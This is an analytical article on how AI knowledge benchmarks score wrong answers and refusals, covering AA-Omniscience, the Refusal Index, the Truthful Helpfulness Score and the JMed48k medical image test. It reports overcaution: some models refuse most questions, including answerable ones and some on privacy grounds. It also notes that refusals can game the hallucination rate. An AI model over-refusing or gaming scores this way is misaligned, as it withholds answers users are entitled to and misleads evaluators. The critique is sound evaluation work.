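- hallucination rate: i/(p + i + a)

The index is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. It runs from −100, for a model that gets everything wrong, to 100, for one that gets everything right.

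The hallucination rate is harder to interpret because it excludes correct answers. Of the questions the model did not get fully right, it is the percentage that the model answered wrongly. Most people who hear that a model has an "88 per cent hallucination rate" will probably assume that 88 per cent of its answers are false.

Journalists have made similar mistakes. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54 per cent accuracy and an 88 per cent hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142 per cent of the total. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes the rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts, which, taken literally, would be 100 per cent for every model.

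The share of all questions that a model answered wrongly is easy to recover. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both as fractions, it is

i/N = H × (1 − A)

and the index is therefore 100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

The choice of denominator also means that a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and refuses the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50 per cent. If it began refusing 20 of the questions it had been getting right, the rate would fall to 30/80, or 37.5 per cent, with the same number of wrong answers. Likewise, if a model that refused those 20 questions learned to answer them correctly, its rate would rise from 37.5 to 50 per cent.

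The rate is still useful because it shows how a model behaves when it fails to produce the right answer, which accuracy does not. But models could have answered some of the questions they refused, so Jackson and colleagues go too far when they also describe the rate as covering cases where the model "doesn't know the right answer". On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have got about a quarter of the questions it had refused right when told to guess.

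### The launch results

In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its "high" reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on the index, although its accuracy was three points lower. In the table below, the first two columns of figures and the 4.8 in the last column are published. The other figures are calculated from rounded numbers and may be off by about a point. "Answers given" excludes partially correct replies.

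| Model | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, of all questions (%) | Wrong, of answers given (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 46 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 56 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | 58 | −6 |

Grok 4 got 39 per cent of the questions fully right. It gave wrong answers to 64 per cent of the rest, which is also 39 per cent of the whole test. Its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled, leaving its unrounded index slightly above zero. GPT-5 got as many questions fully right but gave wrong answers to another 10 per cent of the test, where Grok 4 mostly refused.

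Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported at launch, less than a third of GPT-5's. (The announcement gives the rate as both 26 and 28 per cent; the paper gives 26.) Its index is still negative because it got only 16 per cent of the questions right and 22 per cent wrong. With 16 per cent right, it would have needed a hallucination rate below about 19 per cent to score above zero.

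When Claude 4.5 Haiku answered, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, or slightly more. Its rate was low because it answered far fewer questions. Jackson and colleagues call it more reliable than models of similar accuracy, which is fair in that it made fewer false statements over the whole test. But a user had no more reason to trust an answer from it than one from GPT-5.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released shortly afterwards, had the opposite profile. The Decoder reports an accuracy of 53 per cent, a hallucination rate of 88 per cent and an index of 13, well ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 41 per cent of the questions and refused very few, but it gave enough correct answers to outweigh the penalty, so a more cautious model does not always score higher.

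The formula also helps check reported figures. The Decoder attributes the 39 per cent accuracy and 81 per cent hallucination rate to GPT-5.1, but the figures are for GPT-5. They give an index of −10, whereas GPT-5.1's index was above zero.

### Whether the penalty should be one

A model that refused all 6,000 questions would have an index of zero, and in November 2025 this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but no model came close to doing it. The most cautious one refused 58 per cent of the questions and the next 35 per cent. (The first was almost certainly Claude 4.5 Haiku, whose right and wrong answers together cover only about 38 per cent of the test.)

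The AA-Omniscience paper suggests that a later version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer. The table shows the launch figures rescored with that penalty and with a penalty of three points.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5 | −6 | −50 |
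| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a wrong answer loses half a point, all four models score higher than the model that refuses every question, and Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4 are too close to rank. If it loses three points, all four score far below zero, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scores highest of them despite having the fewest correct answers.

Ranking a model that never answers fourth is not obviously a mistake. Most of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, so if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a person would have been better off without them. With easier questions, the same models could have scored well above zero under the same penalty. The more lasting problem is that a model that answers everything and is right half the time scores zero, the same as one that never answers, so a reader needs the accuracy or the hallucination rate to tell them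 apart.

A penalty of one has some advantages. The sign of the score shows whether right answers outnumber wrong ones, and the implied threshold for answering, 50 per cent confidence, is easy to explain. Jackson and colleagues also argue that the index matches a model's expected usefulness in practice, but that depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked, which the benchmark does not measure.

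The harm from a wrong answer must vary a great deal across the 42 topics. A programmer who gets the wrong version number for a software library will usually find out when the code fails, but someone who gets the wrong dose limit for a medicine may not find out in time. The argument for a half-point penalty is based on where a model that answered nothing would rank, not on how much harm errors do. For health and law, an argument based on harm would probably support a penalty above one point.

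So the penalty of one for a wrong answer is best treated as a convention. The choice matters little as long as the accuracy (A) and hallucination rate (H) appear next to the index, because a reader who prefers a penalty of L can calculate A − L × H(1 − A) and rank the models again. But the reader cannot calculate how the models would have behaved if the prompt had stated that penalty.

### Version 1.1

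Artificial Analysis replaced the original test in October 2026 with a new version of 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty questions, and added others. It also publishes a new public sample, on which the 86 models tested at launch scored almost the same as on the private questions.

The main score is now called the "AA-Omniscience Net Score" but works the same way. The hallucination rate keeps its name and denominator. Most models score lower than on the original test because the questions changed, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

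The grader has also changed. Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than the alternatives they tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched from a later Gemini model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The same update changed the graders of two other tests, and most models' scores on the Intelligence Index, the firm's composite of several benchmarks, moved by less than a point.

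At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate, lowest first | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

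The words in brackets are settings for how much reasoning the model does. The net scores for the two Claude models are at the "max" setting.

Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent of the questions right and, since its net score was 46, about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it got about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had less knowledge, or at least answered less often, but it scored higher because it made fewer errors. If each error lost half a point, as Jackson and colleagues once suggested, the two would be nearly level, with 56 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 57 for Claude Fable 5.1, so the size of the penalty determines which model leads.

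Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4 per cent, but its net score was not in the top three. With so few errors, it could have missed the top three only if it got no more than about half of the questions right.

Newer models have since changed the accuracy ranking. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on version 1.1, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

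AA-Omniscience supplies 15 of the Intelligence Index's 100 points, but the net score doesn't count towards them. Artificial Analysis awards 10 points for accuracy and 5 for the "non-hallucination rate", which is one minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would get 5 of the 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

A correct answer can even lower this combined score, because of the hallucination rate's denominator. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and refuses 10, which is close to Claude Fable 5.1's result. It gets 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for its hallucination rate of 22/32, for a total of 8.36. If it instead answers one of the refused questions correctly, its accuracy points rise to 6.90, but its hallucination rate rises to 22/31, which is worth only 1.45 points. The total falls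 to 8.35.

The loss is tiny and occurs only when accuracy and the hallucination rate are both high. Still, a model in this position gains nothing by answering a question it had refused, however likely its answer is to be correct. Under the net score, the same correct answer would add a full point.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 answers more often

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, reports that a newer model became less likely to abstain. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted users can get direct access to it.

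Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, with no web search, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1. That was slightly below Mythos 5's score, though within the error bars, and above every other Claude model's.

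The small fall in the net score is weak evidence that the model got worse. The original public set had 600 questions, and a net score of 0.57 on that many questions has a 95 per cent margin of error of up to about seven points on the hundred-point scale. The drop in abstentions is more informative because it shows a change in behaviour that the net score barely reflects.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar result when it compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the full original benchmark. The last three rows below follow from the first two.

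| Measure (%, except the index) | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Partially correct or refused | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| Omniscience Index | 43.4 | 43.4 |

The hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the share of questions with a wrong answer rose by less than two. The rate overstates the change because its denominator shrank as the model got more questions right.

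The share of questions that the model refused or answered only partially fell by 3.6 percentage points from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1, and the shares of right and wrong answers each rose by half that amount. The two models therefore tie when a wrong answer subtracts one point. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 if the penalty is smaller, and lower if it is larger.

Anthropic's 0.57 would be 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. Several differences could contribute to this gap. Anthropic used only the public questions, which may have been in training data, and it used three grades instead of four. Artificial Analysis also tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, so older models answered some of the requests. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 is more reliable than comparing scores across the two sets of results.

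## The Refusal Index: asking refused questions again

Counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals show how often a model refused, but not whether it refused the questions it would have got wrong.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Two of its tests, both run without web search, checked for false statements. One asked for facts about real people, such as birth dates and spouses, and the other was SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused as many as 70 per cent of the questions in these tests, yet their accuracy on the questions they answered was low.

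On SimpleQA, the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers as OpenAI's o3, which attempted nearly every question. This is a little surprising, because a model that refuses the questions it is most likely to get wrong should have a better ratio on the rest. Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent of the questions about music and got only 25 per cent of the music questions it attempted right. It may have known very little about music, or it may have refused many questions it could have answered and attempted many it couldn't. An evaluator has to ask the refused questions again to tell which.

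### Two passes over the same test

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the *Refusal Index*, a metric based on this idea. Computing it requires two passes over a test.

In the first pass, the model may answer a question or return the word UNANSWERED. The prompt includes ten example questions with replies, and in the most cautious version six of those replies are UNANSWERED. Code searches for that exact word, and a language model grades all other replies by SimpleQA's rules and catches refusals phrased differently. In the second pass, the model must guess the answer to each question it refused.

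Every question then belongs to one of four groups. Here are two invented models on a test of 100 questions.

| Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 40 | 40 |
| Answered, wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, right when forced | 10 | 40 |
| Refused, wrong when forced | 40 | 10 |
| Refusal Index | 0.80 | 0 |

In the first pass, Models A and B each have 40 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 50 refusals, so every metric in the earlier sections gives them the same score. In the second pass, Model A gets 80 per cent of its refused questions wrong, compared with 20 per cent of the questions it answered in the first pass. For Model B the figure is 20 per cent in both cases, so its refusals are no better than random at picking out the questions it would get wrong.

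### Definition and estimation

The Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It compares the order of the questions by how likely the model is to refuse them with their order by how likely it is to get them wrong. The index is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only the order matters, so a model can't raise its index just by refusing all questions more often.

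(Taken literally, the paper's definition counts a refusal as an error, which would create some correlation automatically. The estimation procedure avoids this by using the forced answers.)

A single run shows whether the model refused a question, but not how likely it was to refuse. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how strongly it invites a refusal and one for how difficult it is. The model refuses when the first score passes a threshold, and is wrong when the second passes another. They also assume that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution across questions, with correlation ρ. Statisticians call this setup a Gaussian copula, and they call ρ a tetrachoric correlation when it is estimated from yes-or-no data.

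The calculation has three steps:

1. Let r be the share of questions refused in the first pass, and μ the share the model gets wrong once it has answered everything. The thresholds are Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.
2. Find the ρ that makes the observed sizes of the four groups most likely.
3. Convert it to a rank correlation: Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

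Model A refused half of the questions and would have got half of all the questions wrong, so both thresholds are zero. The share of questions both refused and wrong should then be 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. The observed share is 0.40, which gives ρ = 0.81 and an index of 0.80.

If a model refuses every question or none, there is no correlation to estimate. The published code returns zero in both cases, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding that the model refuses at random.

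Pan and colleagues compared the Gaussian copula, which assumes that the hidden scores are normal, with three alternatives and found that it had the best average fit. This is weak evidence for normality, because once r and μ are fixed, the four groups have only one free number between them, and any one-parameter curve that can reach that number will fit perfectly. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) used tetrachoric correlations on models' yes-or-no judgments of whether they could solve a problem. They found signs that the normal assumption failed on two benchmarks, one of scientific programming and one of mathematics, and that models that nearly always gave the same reply contributed little signal.

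### Results for 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models. These are some of their results on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Accuracy on attempted (%) | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9 | 85 | 58 | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 93 | 37 | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 74 | 20 | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 50 | 32 | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
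| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 6 | 36 | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 41 | 14 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

The two Claude models have the highest index of all 16, so by this measure Sonnet 4 was better than most at refusing questions it would have got wrong. But the rounded figures, including its index of 0.52, imply that it got roughly a fifth of the refused questions right when forced to answer. For every hundred questions asked, it refused about 17 that it could have answered correctly and gave 9 correct answers.

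A model's accuracy explains only about 24 per cent of the variation in the index. The developer seems to matter more. The Claude models and most of the Qwen models did better than their accuracy would predict, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. One row of the full results needs correcting, because the estimate for Gemma-3-12B (0.25) lies outside its own 95 per cent interval (−0.07 to 0.19).

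The other four datasets were PreciseWikiQA, whose questions come from Wikipedia, and three sets from FaithEval, in which the prompt includes a misleading, contradictory or incomplete passage. For the five models with published results, the average index was 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.56 with misleading passages. It fell to 0.24 with contradictory passages and 0.32 with passages that lacked the answer. The last two sets have no reference answers, so Pan and colleagues had to mix them with PreciseWikiQA questions to compute an index.

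Pan and colleagues call what they measure "knowledge-aware refusal", but a model could get a good index without any insight into its own knowledge, just by recognising the kinds of question that most models get wrong. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that this happens with stated confidence. On factual questions, the 20 models they tested largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. One model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted the model's own.

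### When the prompt asks for more caution

The main argument for the index is that a developer can't change it much by changing the prompt. Pan and colleagues ran five models on SimpleQA with four first-pass prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. The table gives the standard deviation of each metric across the four prompts, as a percentage of its mean, averaged over the five models.

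| Metric | Variation across prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 39 |
| Accuracy | 31 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 19 |
| F-score | 22 |
| Score with a penalty for each attempt | 47 |
| Refusal Index | 9 |

In every model, the most cautious prompt lowered accuracy and the F-score and raised accuracy on attempted questions. A developer could therefore improve a model's leaderboard score on any of these three measures by rewording one instruction. The index moved much less, which suggests that the prompts mostly shifted the threshold for refusing without changing which questions a model was most likely to refuse. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with a variation of 23 per cent. Three of the other four models are versions of Qwen, so the evidence that the index is stable comes mostly from one model family.

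The index also shows how many correct answers a model loses by refusing more questions. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses half. If it refuses at random, it keeps 25 correct answers. With an index of 0.80 it keeps 40, and with a perfect index it keeps all 50.

Pan and colleagues checked the index against a slower method. They asked each question 100 times and measured the model's readiness to answer as the share of replies that were not refusals. The index had a correlation of 0.85 with how well this share separated right answers from wrong ones, higher than any other metric they tried. The index needs about 25 per cent more questions than the F-score to reach a similar precision.

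The claim that the index ranks models consistently is less convincing. Across eight test settings, agreement between the rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect and random rankings would score 0.25) was 0.47 for the index, compared with 0.87 for accuracy and 0.90 for the F-score. The index comes out ahead, with 0.49 against 0.39 for the F-score, only after a statistical adjustment that removes whatever accuracy and the refusal rate can explain. That adjustment is reasonable for testing whether the index adds anything to those two figures, but someone who wants to know which model refuses most sensibly will still get a somewhat different ranking from each test.

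### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

An earlier metric rewards well-chosen refusals without a second pass, by comparing a model with an older version of itself. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, were training models to say "I don't know" and wanted one number for whether the training had helped. They plotted each model as a point, with its share of correct answers on one axis and its share of wrong answers on the other, and defined the *Truthful Helpfulness Score* (THS) as a ratio of areas on this plot. The formula simplifies to

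THS = C − W × (C₀/W₀)

where C and W are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and C₀ and W₀ are the same shares before it.

The THS is a net score whose penalty for errors depends on how many questions the original model got right and wrong. If that model got as many right as wrong, each error subtracts one point. A trained model that refuses at random loses right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so both its THS and its Refusal Index are zero. Unlike the Refusal Index, the THS also rises when a model learns more facts.

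Taking the penalty from the original model means an evaluator doesn't have to choose one, but the result is rather arbitrary. Llama 3 8B Instruct got 66.8 per cent of one multiple-choice test right and 33.1 per cent wrong, so each later error lost it about two points. On a harder set of open questions it got 40.3 per cent right and 59.7 per cent wrong, so an error deducted only two thirds of a point. The difference doesn't reflect how much harm an error does. Two models with different initial scores also get different penalties, so their results are hard to compare.

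Zhu and colleagues introduced the THS because they thought earlier refusal-aware metrics were flawed. In one example they constructed, a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. After training, one version gets 30 right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50, while another gets 30 right, gets 15 wrong and refuses 55. The version with 15 errors is clearly better, but by their calculation seven earlier metrics rank the one with 20 higher.

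Some of this criticism is correct. A metric called "rely" gives the worse version 0.550 and the better one 0.548, because it puts more weight on plain accuracy as refusals increase. Another metric, like conditional scoring, ignores refused questions and so rewards skipping them.

Zhu and colleagues misapplied two of the other metrics. "Reliable accuracy" is accuracy on attempted questions, and "effective reliability" is the net score per question with a penalty of one. The published figures fit only if an answer counts as right whenever the *original* model got that question right. Scored on their own answers, the two versions get 0.60 and 0.67 for reliable accuracy, and 0.10 and 0.15 for effective reliability. Both metrics then rank them correctly, and effective reliability gives the same figures as the THS.

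The THS is still in use. *FaithRL* (2026) adopts it and gives an example in which a model becomes more accurate than its baseline but scores −60 per cent because its errors increase much more than its correct answers.

### Whether a forced answer shows what the model knew

The Refusal Index treats the forced answer as evidence of what the model could have said when it refused. Some support for this comes from *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), which reports that Qwen3-8B, answering from documents it had retrieved, was right on 54 per cent of the questions it chose to answer but only 11 per cent of those it first declined and was then made to answer. If the model had declined questions at random, the two figures would have been close.

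But the second pass also changes the prompt, which can itself cause refusals. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false logic questions that all had definite answers. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option made little difference.

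When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions that models had declined, the models got about 66 per cent right. They take this as proof that the models could answer, but random guessing would get 50 per cent. If a model either knew the answer or guessed blindly, a score of 66 per cent means it knew about a third of the answers. Lucky guesses are much rarer on SimpleQA, where the model has to produce a name or a date, so forced answers are easier to interpret there than on tests with only a few options.

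Pan and colleagues checked whether their prompts affected accuracy. When a model answered the same question under two different prompts, its answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90 per cent of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two sets of answers that were each right 5 per cent of the time, on unrelated questions, would also agree about 90 per cent of the time. The check also doesn't cover questions that a model refuses under every first-pass prompt, where the forced answer matters most.

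Random variation is a separate problem. Ling and colleagues repeated each abstained question three times and got an abstention every time in 66 per cent of cases. That is far more than chance would produce, but a third of the abstentions did not always recur. Forced answers can also vary, and Pan and colleagues collect only one per question.

This variation pushes the index towards zero. Suppose a model refuses half of the questions 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, and is as likely to get each question wrong as to refuse it. By definition, its Refusal Index is 1. But if refusals and errors vary independently from one run to the next, a single pair of passes would on average find 34 questions in 100 both refused and wrong, and the estimate would be 0.52. This equals the best score in Pan and colleagues' results, so part of the gap between the models they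 tested and a perfect score may be noise. Repeating both passes several times would show how much, but would take more computation.

Policy refusals cause the opposite error. In the joint evaluation, a SimpleQA question asked which building the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married in. Opus 4 answered correctly, while Sonnet 4 declined, citing safety and privacy. A model that declines for such reasons may still decline when told always to answer, and Pan and colleagues grade any refusal in the second pass as wrong.

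Policy refusals that a model repeats in the second pass can raise its index a lot. Model B in the first example refused 50 questions at random and had an index of zero. Suppose 20 of those were policy refusals that it repeated, and it could have answered 16 of them correctly. Its refused questions would now count as 24 right and 26 wrong, and its index would rise to about 0.50, close to the best models in the study, even though it was no better at refusing the questions it would get wrong.

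Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely refuse when told to answer, and they warn that the index may not apply to safety refusals. Research on models' internals also supports treating knowledge-based and safety-based refusals separately. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two share an internal component but each also has parts of its own. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.2 3B, the signal for whether the model will refuse is separate from the signal for whether an attempted answer will be right.

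Repeated policy refusals are probably too rare on trivia questions to affect the result much, but they could dominate it on questions about medicine or computer security. An evaluator who uses the index in those fields should remove policy refusals before computing it and publish how many questions the model refused twice.

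## JMed48k: one medical image test scored three ways

Some studies test a model under two conditions and report the difference between its scores as the result. If the model refuses much more often in one condition, that difference depends on how the evaluator scores refusals. For example, Xun and colleagues published one such difference for JMed48k, a May 2026 benchmark of Japanese licensing examinations, under strict, conditional and imputed scoring.

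They tested 21 models on 12,484 recent questions. Of these, 9,905 contain only text, and 2,579 come with at least one image, such as an X-ray, a photograph of an eye, a chart or a chemical structure. Most models did worse on the questions with images, but those are different questions and may be harder for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the images, Xun and colleagues gave 20 of the models each of the 2,579 questions twice, once with its images and once with the same text and no images. (The remaining model, DeepSeek-R1, accepts only text.)

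Every question then has one of four outcomes. The examples below show how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from the 2021 examination for physicians. The last column gives its results on all 2,579 questions.

| Outcome | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | Which indicator defines categories A1 to A3 on a chart of kidney disease? (protein in the urine) | 55.5 |
| Right only with the image | Which hormone does line A on a graph represent? (prolactin) | 24.9 |
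| Right only without the image | How should a doctor treat a 25-day-old baby who vomits after feeds? (lay her on her right side) | 4.5 |
| Wrong both times | Which part of the heart looks abnormal on a CT scan? (right ventricle) | 15.1 |

The kidney question can be answered from textbook knowledge, so the chart adds nothing. In the baby's case, the image made Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer worse, because the model read the X-ray as showing a twisted bowel and recommended emergency surgery.

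The *image effect* is the second share minus the third, here 24.9 − 4.5 = 20.4 points. It also equals the accuracy with images (80.4 per cent) minus the accuracy without them (60.0 per cent). Xun and colleagues read a large effect as a sign that a model uses the images. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had the largest effect, at 23.1 points, followed by GPT-5 at 22.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models built for medicine had effects close to zero.

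### What counts as a correct answer

The prompt specifies a JSON object with one field for the answer and one for a brief reason. It includes no instructions for declining to answer.

Code alone extracts and marks the answers, so the same reply always gets the same score. About 2,700 of the 12,484 questions require more than one option. For 95 questions the health ministry recognised more than one acceptable answer, and the code accepts any of them. In calculation questions the code keeps only the digits and joins them, so "9.0" becomes 90 and fails to match an official answer of 9. Xun and colleagues left out 93 questions that had no usable official answer.

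Xun and colleagues count refusals, unreadable replies, server errors and missing results as wrong, so that every model's score has the same denominator and no model gains by skipping hard questions.

These reasons are good for a single accuracy figure but weaker for a difference between two runs. A model that often writes its answers in the wrong format will probably do so with and without images, so most of the lost points cancel out. Refusals caused by a missing image occur in only one of the runs, so the points lost to them stay in the difference.

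### Refusing because the figure is missing

For the run without images, the code deletes the images and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the question still refers to a numbered figure in a separate booklet, which the model has not received.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini sometimes respond with a valid JSON object in which the answer field is empty. The reason field then explains, in Japanese, that the model cannot answer because the figure was not provided. This is true, and it makes these replies abstentions. GPT-5 refused 289 of the 2,579 questions, or 11.2 per cent, and GPT-5 mini refused 524, or 20.3 per cent. (The main text of the JMed48k paper calls this "a small fraction", which is hard to square with one question in five.)

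Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the hormone question even without the graph. It said line A was hCG, a hormone of early pregnancy, and explained that the line had hCG's characteristic peak, though it had no line to look at. The answer was wrong and scored zero, as a refusal would have. But some such answers will be right by luck, and each one raises the model's accuracy without images and lowers its image effect. A model that refuses gets no lucky points, so strict scoring makes it look more dependent on images than a model that guesses.

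OpenAI counts refusing to answer when an image is missing as progress. In a test described in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the company removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. Its older model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9 per cent of the time.

GPT-5 answered almost 89 per cent of the JMed48k questions when they were given without their images. It got 64 per cent of those answers right, and many of the questions, like the one on kidney disease, don't need the image, so the high answer rate is a less serious fault than it may seem. The settings also differ, as OpenAI's figure is for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, whereas Xun and colleagues switched it off wherever a model allowed.

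*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an older study, shows the same distortion. It tested six models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. With the images removed, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 37 or 38 per cent right, while GPT-4o got 3.4 per cent because it often refused. Random guessing would have scored about 20 per cent.

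On the study's larger set of questions from the same journal, GPT-4o's score fell 29.6 points when the images were removed, about twice the next largest drop. This could mean that GPT-4o relied on images far more than the other models did, but Gu and colleagues recognise that its low score on the 175 questions may reflect appropriate caution. A multiple-choice score well below chance suggests that some of the zeros may not be wrong answers.

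### The image effect under each rule

Let W be the accuracy with images. Without images, let c be the number of correct answers, a the number of refusals and N the number of questions. If the evaluator credits refused questions with an accuracy of g, the image effect is

W − (c + g × a) / N

Strict scoring sets g to zero, and imputed scoring takes it from the model's forced guesses. The published figures are enough to reproduce the imputed results.

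| Step (per cent or points) | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 79.7 | 72.3 |
| Accuracy without images, refusals scored zero | 56.8 | 49.2 |
| Refused without images | 11.2 | 20.3 |
| Right when forced to guess | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| Credit for refusals (row 3 × row 4) | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Accuracy without images, with this credit | 59.6 | 54.2 |
| Imputed image effect (row 1 − row 6) | 20.1 | 18.1 |

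Conditional scoring drops each refused question from both runs, including the run with the image. These are the results for the four models with the largest effects under strict scoring.

| Model | Strict | Conditional | Imputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.1 | 12.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 | 22.9 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Xun and colleagues report that models outside the GPT-5 family almost never refused, so the Gemini figures stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro is third under strict scoring and first under the other two. GPT-5 mini loses almost 11 points under conditional scoring and falls from first place to sixth, behind the open models Gemma 4 and GLM-4.6V.

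Xun and colleagues use strict scoring for their main results but say the other two rules better represent how the models use images. They present the conditional and imputed figures as bounds on the true effect. This seems to overrate conditional scoring, which removes the questions where the images matter most.

The published figures imply that images helped more on the questions the models refused than on the rest. GPT-5 must have answered about 81 per cent of the non-refused questions correctly with images, given its conditional effect of 17.0 points. Its accuracy with images on all the questions was 79.7 per cent, so it must have got about 70 per cent of the refused questions right with images. Its forced guesses on those questions without images were right 25 per cent of the time. Images therefore raised its accuracy by about 45 points on the refused questions, compared with 17 on the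 rest. For GPT-5 mini, the same calculation gives 66 per cent right on the refused questions with images and 24.5 per cent without, a difference of about 41 points, compared with 12 on the rest.

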